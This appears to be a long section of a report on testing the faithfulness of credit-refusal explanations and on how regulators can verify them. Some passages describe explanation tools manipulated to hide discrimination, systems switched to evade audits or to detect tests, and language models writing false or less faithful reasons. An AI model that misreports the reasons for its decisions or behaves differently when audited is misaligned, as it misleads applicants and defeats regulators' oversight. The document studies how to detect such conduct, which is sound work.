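A tester can easily remove a factor from a text by deleting words. A credit model usually needs a value for every input, so the tester has to substitute one, such as the value for a typical approved applicant. The choice of substitute can change the result. It can also produce a file unlike any in the training data, such as one for a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the model's output for that file may reveal little about how it treats real people.

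### How the measures disagree

To prove that the three measures can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues built a small model with four factors, each present or absent. With all four present, support for the decision is 20 points. Removing one factor at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They then compared three explanations of the same decision. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treated each explanation as naming the two factors to which it gives the most points.

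| Explanation | Points for factors 1 to 4 | Factors named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation A gets a perfect score for infidelity because it predicts the effect of removing any single factor. It comes last on the other two measures because factors 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other. Removing one of them takes off only 1 or 2 points, while removing both takes off 19. Infidelity, as set up here, does not detect this because it tests only single changes.

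The model is otherwise normal in that adding a factor never lowers its score. The example proves that conflicts can happen, but doesn't show how often they do in practice. Shanklin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in a common form and found that they differ in three ways. The first is which comparisons the tester makes. A tester can remove the factors named in the explanation, remove everything else, or change factors at random, one at a time or in groups.

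The tester must also decide which model response counts in the explanation's favour. For comprehensiveness, the model's support for the decision should fall when the named factors are removed. For sufficiency, support should stay high when only those factors remain. For infidelity, support should change by the predicted amount, so a larger fall than predicted counts as an error.

The last choice is how to combine the results. Most of the eight measures take an average, which can hide one large error among many small ones. Another uses a correlation, which checks only whether the predicted and actual effects rise and fall together. Suppose an explanation of the four-factor model gave the factors 6, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, half the true effect of removing each one. Its correlation with the single-factor effects would be perfect, but its infidelity would be nearly 10. This error would matter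 to an applicant who was told how many points she lost for each factor, though it may not matter to a lender that only wants to list the factors in order.

On this view, the measures test different statements rather than measuring one quantity more or less well. This is convincing for the eight measures, but it lets a company pick whichever test its explanations pass. A test is therefore more credible if the company stated beforehand what its explanations mean and which measure fits that meaning.

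### Shapley values and the refused applicant

These choices affect the notice that the lending app's applicant receives, for example. Her late payment adds 3 points to her score and her inquiries add 2.5. Her short credit history and high credit use add 4 points, but only when both are present.

The points are log-odds. If one in five people like her defaults, the odds of default are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.25, about −1.4. Each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 4 points multiply them by about 55.

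Converting her 9.5 points into a probability requires a starting point. If the approved applicant the lender compares her with had odds of default of 1 to 10,000, her own chance of default would be about 57 percent. It would be about 2.4 percent without the 4 joint points, and about 6 percent without the late payment.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a credit model, the factors are the players and the difference between two applicants' scores is the payoff. The calculation starts with the approved applicant's file and switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one by one, recording how much each switch adds. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results:

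*φ(g) = sum over D of [ |D|! × (m − |D| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ v(D and g) − v(D) ]*

In this formula, *m* is the number of factors, *D* is any group of factors that does not include *g*, and *v(D)* is the score when only the factors in *D* have switched. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *D* switch before *g*.

The four factors can be switched in 24 different orders. In the 12 orders where the short history switches before the high credit use, the history adds nothing and the credit use adds 4. In the other 12, the history adds 4 and the credit use adds nothing, so each averages 2. The late payment adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 in every order. The four values add up to 9.5, the full difference between the two applicants. The late payment and the inquiries, the reasons in the app's message, have the two highest values.

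Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed this method for credit notices, and the bank applied for a patent on it. The researchers first group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. Grouping also makes the calculation easier. Four factors have 16 possible combinations, but 40 have more than a trillion, so software for large models usually estimates Shapley values. Sovrano and colleagues warn that some of these estimates are less faithful than the exact values.

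### Why both notices have a defence

A lender that ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would name the short history and the high credit use, because correcting either removes all 4 joint points. A third notice could name the credit use and the late payment. The table applies the measures to all three notices. It uses log-odds for the score and replaces removed factors with the approved applicant's values.

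| Factors named in the notice | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Largest gain from correcting one named factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| High credit use, late payment | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |

The lender can defend the first notice by arguing that Shapley values count every point exactly once. The separate corrections, worth 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 points, add up to 13.5, although her score is only 9.5 points above the approved applicant's. The first notice also has the best sufficiency of the three.

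The applicant can defend the second by arguing that a notice should lead her to whatever matters most in her file. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if her credit use was misreported, the Shapley notice would give her no reason to check it.

Her argument does not produce a general rule, however. Suppose a model adds 4 points if an applicant has either a bankruptcy or a foreclosure, and she has both. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so a ranking that corrects each factor separately would score both at zero, and the notice might mention neither. Shapley values would assign 2 points to each.

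The third notice has the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency, since high credit use adds nothing without the short history. It is probably the most useful to this applicant, because its two factors account for 7 of her 9.5 points if she corrects both, and she can pay down a card much faster than she can lengthen her credit history. But it would not be selected by ranking the factors by Shapley value or by the effect of correcting each one separately.

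The reasons in the notice also depend on which approved applicant the lender chooses for comparison, even if the refused applicant and the model stay the same. Suppose the approved applicant also had high credit use but had a long history. The refused applicant's credit use would then be no different and would get zero points, her short history would get all 4, and the notice would list the short history and the late payment.

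Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice should explain where the applicant fell short of approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B makes a similar comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their own illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The case for comparing with someone who only just qualified is good, but it doesn't settle how to treat effects that inputs have in combination.

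### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

Real credit models have far more inputs than this example, and lenders often buy software to find the reasons for a refusal. Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested such software for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of these tools for American lending rules.

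The researchers used real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They picked 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10 percent according to one of their models, and treated them as refused. Five companies, whose individual results are anonymous, used their tools to name four factors behind each refusal. The researchers added four versions of the free tools SHAP and LIME. The tools had to explain several models, from a logistic regression (a traditional scoring formula) with a few dozen inputs to complex models with hundreds.

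In one test, the researchers looked for the applicant most similar to the refused one on the four named factors and checked whether the model approved that person. If it did, something outside the four factors must have mattered. This test resembles sufficiency, but it uses real people instead of artificial files. In the other test, which is closer to comprehensiveness, they improved the four factors in the refused applicant's file and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. As a benchmark, they repeated both tests with four randomly chosen factors.

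| How the tool chose the four factors | Complex models: similar applicants approved | Complex models: change in default risk | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: change in default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, factors that raised risk most | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

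On the complex models, the SHAP tools in the first row clearly found relevant factors. Changing those factors lowered the risk more than changing the factors most closely correlated with them. LIME did little better than chance, and improving the factors it identified slightly raised the average risk. A lender that used LIME on such a model could send many customers reasons that had little to do with their refusals.

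How a lender sets up a tool also matters. Some SHAP versions ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction, which can select factors that helped the applicant. With one of these versions, the complex models approved 24 percent of the similar applicants.

On the logistic regression, SHAP did better at finding factors that refused applicants had in common, but improving the factors that LIME named reduced the risk by more. So the conflict between measures also occurs with commercial tools and real credit data. These averages cover only four SHAP versions and three LIME versions, and the results varied a good deal within each group.

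Even the better tools often named different factors. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors for the same applicant, while two LIME tools shared an average of 0.3. Some of this disagreement is trivial, since one tool might name the average balance on all accounts and another the average balance on store cards. When the researchers grouped inputs that described similar information, the SHAP figure rose to about 2.3. An applicant could still get a partly different letter if the lender kept the same model but changed its software supplier.

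The study has important limits. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers could show that a tool beat random factors but not that it had found the most important ones. The data provider hid the names of some inputs. The study also didn't cover how lenders translate inputs into the phrases customers read, a step where a lender could pick the wrong phrase even after starting with the right factors. The models were also less refined than those lenders use.

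### Testing a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation is the easiest kind to test because it already contains a prediction. A tester makes the stated change, leaves the rest of the file alone and runs the model again. The app could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her with lower credit use. Her late payment also counted against her, but it would be false to tell her that clearing it would have led to approval, because she would still have been just above the app's limit.

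A good counterfactual should also give the smallest change that reverses the decision. Phillips and colleagues describe research that tested this by looking at how far a counterfactual is from the original file. If the app tells her that cutting her credit use to 10 percent would reverse the decision, when 50 percent would have been enough, its statement is true but she could spend months saving unnecessarily.

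A counterfactual can also pass the test without giving the reason for the refusal. An extra million dollars in savings would get most people a loan, but that does not mean the lender refused them for lacking it. A tester should treat "we would have approved you if" and "we refused you because" as separate statements.

Changing one input at a time can also mislead when inputs move together. An applicant who pays down her cards changes her average credit use, her total debt and perhaps her highest balance of the year. A test that changes only one of these may understate the benefit of paying down the cards. If she pays them off with a personal loan, the test may overstate it. Testing the model shows how it would treat a changed file, but not how her file would change.

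Blattner and colleagues tested this kind of advice on 3,000 applicants. Companies proposed changes meant to get each applicant approved within a year, ideally no more than four per person. The researchers entered the changes and ran the models again. On average across the companies' tools, the logistic regression then approved 80 percent of the applicants, while the two complex models approved 36 and 27 percent. The most successful tool got 98 percent approved on one complex model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. Many proposals were also unrealistic. On the other complex model, 43 percent were outside the range of changes that anyone in the data had made in a year.

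A lender that plans to give customers this advice should run the same check on every letter before sending it. The check needs only one more run of the model and would catch advice that fails even by the lender's own standards.

### Testing a self-explanation

A language model usually explains a decision it has made with a sentence such as "your income is too unstable". A tester first has to turn this into predictions. Phillips and colleagues describe two ways to do this with human volunteers. In forward simulation, people predict a system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the system's output, and predict how the output would change if the input changed. Mayne and colleagues did much the same with language models making the predictions.

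Phillips and colleagues list these methods as tests of whether people understand an explanation, not whether it is accurate. If the predictions are wrong, the explanation may be false or the reader may have misunderstood it. The ISO/IEC draft defines a term that is closer to what a test of faithfulness needs, "behavioural accuracy", as the match between the results an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes.

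For the explanation about income, a tester could write down two predictions before running anything:

- If the applicant's income were steady and the rest of her file stayed the same, the model would refuse her less often.
- If a file that the model normally approves had her income pattern, the model would refuse it more often.

The first prediction can fail even when the stated reason is genuine, if the file contains other reasons sufficient for a refusal. The second prediction helps detect this by testing whether her income pattern can make the model more likely to refuse. Suppose the model refuses her about as often when her file shows a steady income. If adding her income pattern to a file that the model normally approves also makes no difference, the explanation is very probably false. If refusals of that file rise from 5 to 60 in 100, unstable income does affect the model's decisions,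 and the explanation may be incomplete rather than false.

Small differences can be due to chance. With a refusal rate of about 90 percent and 100 runs on each version of the file, a gap of up to about 8 percentage points could easily be random. With 1,000 runs on each version, the figure falls to under 3 points.

A tester can also use the FinRegLab study's comparison with correlated factors by changing a fact that usually goes along with unstable income, such as frequent job changes. If changing the job history affects refusals much more than changing the income does, the explanation probably contains the wrong one of the two related facts.

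Some explanations are too vague to yield a testable prediction. "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" is compatible with any result. Even "unstable income" is vague until someone decides which figures in the file it refers to, and a lender could defend a failed test by choosing different figures afterwards. To prevent this, the lender can require each explanation from the model to include a specific entry in the file, its current value and a value at which the decision would probably change. The lender can then check each explanation automatically and hold back any letter whose explanation fails.

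## What a regulator can verify when the company controls the explanation

Testing an explanation properly requires access to the model, and the company controls that access. The company may also have an interest in the result. A lender, for example, knows that an applicant who learns the real reason for a refusal might use it in court. A regulator therefore has to check both whether an explanation passes a test and whether the company could have arranged for it to pass.

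### The company's room to choose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. The engineers want the most revealing explanation they can get, while the bank would prefer one that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are useful in cooperative settings and pointless or harmful in adversarial ones.

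The argument holds even if the bank never lies, because the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data with which the method compares the applicant. On a public German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. All of them could be true, and the bank could send the applicant whichever one would help a lawyer least.

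Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction in 94 percent of cases, but SHAP could explain that prediction quite differently for each. In another test, SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from explanations of the same type of model trained on random labels. A sensible-looking explanation may therefore not show that the model has learned anything.

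Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that the owner of a discriminatory model could deliberately make the explanation methods LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless factors. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who reviewed the code could in principle detect some such manipulation. They find it much less clear how an examiner could object to an ordinary choice between two accurate models, even if that choice happened to produce explanations more convenient for the company.

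They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. That fairly describes the lending app case, where the lender could defend several different notices to the applicant. But some reasons are false under any method of explanation. If the model never received her income, "unstable income" did not cause the refusal. A regulator can reject that reason without deciding which of the real factors the lender should have named.

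Bordt and colleagues also argue that people come to trust an expert whose explanations keep proving right, and that an expert who expects more questions has a reason to be truthful. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and never deals with the lender again. A regulator that regularly checks a lender's letters could restore some of that incentive.

### One notice

An applicant with only her own notice can compare it with facts she already knows. If it cites a late payment and she has never paid late, either her file or the explanation is wrong. If she did pay late, she can't tell whether that affected the decision. A regulator with a single complaint starts in the same position.

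Checking whether a lender's explanations are consistent requires comparing several decisions on different files. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic for an individual customer and object that it puts the whole burden of proof on her.

### Many notices and their decisions

A consumer group could collect notices from thousands of people, including some whom the lender approved. It might find that nearly everyone got the same reason, or that an approval contradicts a rule the lender stated. For example, if the lender writes that it refuses anyone who has under two years of credit history and uses more than 80 percent of their limit, one approved applicant who fits that description disproves the rule as stated.

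Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data an auditor would need to judge a company's explanations in general this way. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases with the decision and explanation for each, but can't choose the cases or see the model. Each explanation consists of a region around the customer's file and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions within it. In the example above, the region is everyone with a short history and high credit use, and the rule is "refuse".

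An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the model for at least a chosen share of the people in its region, such as 10 percent. The auditor's task is to estimate how many customers got a bad explanation. The difficulty depends on *λ*, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region used in any explanation. The auditor can fail whenever the number of cases, *n*, is too low:

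*n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))*

Here *ε* is the larger of two margins of error that the auditor accepts, and *c₀* and *c₁* are fixed constants. When *ε* is small, the limit grows almost in proportion to 1/*λ*. With less data than this limit, any method the auditor uses will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a method that succeeds with enough data, and the amount it needs also grows in proportion to 1/*λ*.

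An auditor can only check a rule against other people in the same region. If a region covers one applicant in 1,000, the auditor needs about 50,000 applications to find 50 people in it. If it covers one in a million, the auditor needs about 50 million, more than most lenders will ever receive.

The region an explanation covers can become very small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built an example with data on three nested spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, an explanation that uses a simple linear rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of all cases, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. They designed this example to be difficult, and they accept that if-then rules can be checked on ordinary tables of data with few inputs.

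The theorem concerns the worst case, so some lenders' explanations may be easier to check. It also doesn't cover SHAP, which gives each factor a number but doesn't define a region or a rule. A credit notice that lists only "length of residence" doesn't state a rule either, so a consumer group would have nothing to compare with other people's decisions. Outsiders can rarely establish that a company's explanations are mostly true, though they may occasionally prove that one is false.

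### Repeated queries

A regulator that can submit files of its own choosing can verify much more. It can copy the complainant's file, remove the late payment and see what the system decides, without waiting for a similar applicant. The theorem does not apply to an auditor with this power.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the company's explanations. An examiner looking for discrimination, for example, should test the decisions directly, because the company has no incentive to give explanations that reveal it. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations can reduce the average number of queries an audit needs, but it left incorrect explanations to future research. Ignoring the explanations is therefore good advice for finding discrimination. But an applicant may have waited six months because of what her letter said. Whether the letter was true is a separate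 legal question, which the regulator can answer only by comparing the letter with the model.

The main danger is that the regulator is testing a different system from the one used to refuse the loan applicant. Yadav and colleagues point out that a company could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, switch models for particular inputs, or change the model after an audit. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A regulator can reduce this risk by including old applications in its tests, using results it has obtained from customers. If the system gives different results, the lender has to explain why.

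### The model and its records

A regulator with the original model, the applicant's file and the explanation software can reproduce the refusal and the letter explaining it. It can then check whether the stated factor was an input, whether removing that factor changes the result, and whether a language model altered the reasons when writing the letter.

The regulator can also investigate how the lender chose its explanation method. Suppose the lender tried five reference groups and picked the one that kept postcodes out of its letters. The letters might pass a technical test, but old code and emails, which are often easier to understand than the model, could show why the lender preferred that group.

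Bordt and colleagues warn that even an examiner with full access would need a lot of staff and money to check a system built by a large team, and might be unable to retrain it. Even with all the code and data, the examiner could not show that any one of the reasonable explanation methods was the correct one.

### Cryptographic proofs

Companies often refuse to show outsiders their models because the models are trade secrets. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof, a system that lets a customer check some facts about an explanation without seeing the model. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

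The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the numbers inside the model but prevents the lender from changing them later. When the lender decides on an application, it sends the applicant the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment. If the check succeeds, the lender used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and ran LIME correctly.

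LIME tests randomly altered copies of a file, so a lender that controlled the randomness could influence the result. In ExpProof, the lender and the customer each contribute a random number, so neither can determine the copies alone. The system also saves computation by proving that LIME's final formula is close to the best possible one instead of repeating the whole search.

On three standard datasets, two of them about credit, each proof took at most about a minute and a half to make and about 0.12 seconds to check. A more elaborate version of LIME took nearly five minutes per proof. These times are practical for a loan decision, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models combined five or six decision trees.

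An explanation with a valid proof can still be misleading. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, which ExpProof would certify. Ruling this out would take a further proof of how the company trained the model. LIME also did poorly in FinRegLab's tests on complex credit models, so a lender could prove that it had run LIME correctly and still send its customers irrelevant reasons.

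Other proposals would offer less proof about explanations. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank could prove to an auditor that its credit scores came from the approved model. This proof would reveal whether the bank had secretly changed models, but it covers only the scores, not the reasons given for them.

Large language models are still well beyond what zero-knowledge proofs can handle, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). For now, the paper favours secure hardware that certifies which software it ran. An examiner would compare that certificate with a list of approved versions, and the paper recommends that an independent body keep the list. No regulator appears to require either kind of proof for explanations.

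### What authorities can already demand

In Europe, the most useful powers today are probably those in Article 58 of the GDPR. A data protection authority can carry out audits, demand any information it needs for its tasks, and enter premises to access data processing equipment, subject to procedural law. These powers apply to the lender as controller and to companies that process data for it. The authority can order the lender to correct its practices or stop the processing, and can fine it for refusing access. An audit could reasonably include rerunning the model on a sample of files, though Article 58 doesn't specify how to test an explanation.

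The AI Act gives authorities more technical powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 74(12), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it. This can include remote access through a programming interface. The duty falls on the software firm that built the scoring model, so an authority that wants the letters must use its general powers over the lender.

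Source code is harder to get. An authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to check the product requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and must first have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Section 2 includes the provider's duty to supply correct instructions, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 is in another chapter. A provider could therefore argue that an authority may not demand source code just to check what a lender told an applicant. This would matter little for many tests, since an authority can, for example, run the system to learn whether a late payment changed the result.

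An older EU regulation on product safety also gives market surveillance authorities powers, including the power to acquire samples under a cover identity, which Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them use remotely. In principle, an authority could test a lending app without revealing who it was, which would make it harder for the company to treat the test differently from a real application.

The market surveillance authority for regulated financial institutions is normally the national financial supervisor. Supervisors already examine banks' models and can question the staff who run them, but they have mostly focused on whether a bank might lose money. In its 2025 guide to internal models, the European Central Bank expects banks to be able to explain their machine-learning models, but the guide covers the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, not refusal letters.

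*Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warned that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks manage the risks. That may be sensible for fraud detection, but better performance doesn't excuse a lender for giving a false reason in a notice that the law requires to be accurate.

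In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported on examinations of lenders that used complex credit models. Its examiners had told lenders to test their methods for selecting the reasons given in refusal notices. This is the closest current practice comes to an official test of faithfulness, but it left the testing to the lenders.

### The AI Office and misleading answers

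The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising some systems under the AI Act, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform. The AI Office can order companies to provide access to these systems, explain them, and keep data, and it can appoint outside experts. During an inspection, its officials can question staff and record the answers. The office can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate.

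Financial supervisors still oversee most bank lending systems. The new powers are more relevant to a chatbot that displays its reasoning or a social network that explains its feed. But the AI Act has no general rule that such explanations must be true, so the AI Office might find a false one and be unable to punish it under the Act. The AI Office can fine an operator it supervises for breaching Article 86, even though the Act's main list of finable breaches omits that article.

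Under Article 99(5) of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*), a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This gives authorities a fairly simple way to test a doubtful explanation. They can send a lender the refusal letter an applicant received and ask whether the reasons in it produced the refusal, and how the lender knows. The lender might have to admit that it never checked. If it repeats a false reason, it has misled the authority as well as the customer.

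Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents too. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the market surveillance authority for information, which it must request from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating a lender could use this power to find out whether postcodes were among the model's inputs.

The AI Act's powers over high-risk systems will be of limited use until December 2027 because the rules on those systems are postponed. The powers in Article 58 of the GDPR already apply.

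### The parts of a workable test

A regulator could combine these powers into a routine test of refusal letters. The test would need a stated claim, a sample, a comparison, a threshold and a record from the time of the decision. Authorities already use some of these elements separately, but none appears to have published a test that combines them.

#### The claim

The lender first has to state what its letters mean. It might claim that replacing any listed factor with the value of an applicant who only just qualified would lower the risk score by at least 1 point. If that comparison gave the effects used so far, 3 points for the late payment and 2.5 for the inquiries, the lending app's letter would pass. If the lender also claimed that no unlisted factor would lower the score more, the letter would fail, because high credit use is unlisted and correcting it alone lowers the score by 4. The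 regulator should get the lender's claim before testing and check that it is strong enough to meet the law.

#### The sample

The regulator should draw the letters at random from all refusals, not accept a selection from the lender. The expert in the Vienna dispute proposed a list of cases that had this weakness. If 299 randomly chosen letters all pass, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the lender's letters would fail. The regulator doesn't need a larger sample when there are more inputs, because it can create the comparison it needs for each letter. Sampling some groups of applicants separately would also help, since language models have written less faithful letters for some groups than for others.

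#### The comparison

For each letter, the regulator changes the file as the claim requires and reruns the original model. A scoring model needs only a few runs per letter. A language model might need 100 runs on each version of the file, or about 60,000 for the whole sample, which is still feasible for software.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree, so the regulator has to choose one that matches the claim. Shanklin and colleagues propose a general framework for such measures and add the condition that comparison files be chosen independently of how the model scores them. Without this condition, a lender could try many versions of a file and report only those that support its letter.

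#### The threshold

The regulator needs to decide how large an effect a factor must have to count as a genuine reason, and how many failed letters justify action against the lender. No law sets either number. A modest minimum would require the listed reasons to clearly outperform randomly chosen factors, the benchmark FinRegLab used. A failure rate can help determine a fine or show whether the lender took reasonable care, but it shouldn't excuse an individual letter. Under American credit law, a notice with an invented reason is inaccurate even if all the lender's other notices are correct.

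#### The record

A regulator can verify an explanation only if the lender keeps the applicant's file as the model received it, the model's version and settings, the reference data, the result and the letter sent to the applicant. In the United States, Regulation B already requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used and the notice for 25 months. It does not clearly require them to keep a working copy of the model.

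The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases, and financial institutions must keep them with their other regulatory records (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). Authorities can request the logs under Article 21 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). But the duty to record events doesn't explicitly cover explanations, so a log could satisfy it without showing which reasons the lender sent.

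A lender could make its records more convincing by sending the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each model version before using it. The regulator could later check that the model it received for testing matched the fingerprint. This takes far less computing than ExpProof, because the regulator can inspect the model and doesn't need a proof that keeps the model secret.

Records are hardest to keep when the lender rents a language model from another company, which may update or withdraw it at any time. The lender could negotiate continued access to the old version for as long as customers can complain. If the supplier refuses, the lender can make the decision with a scoring model it controls and use the language model only to put the reasons into words.
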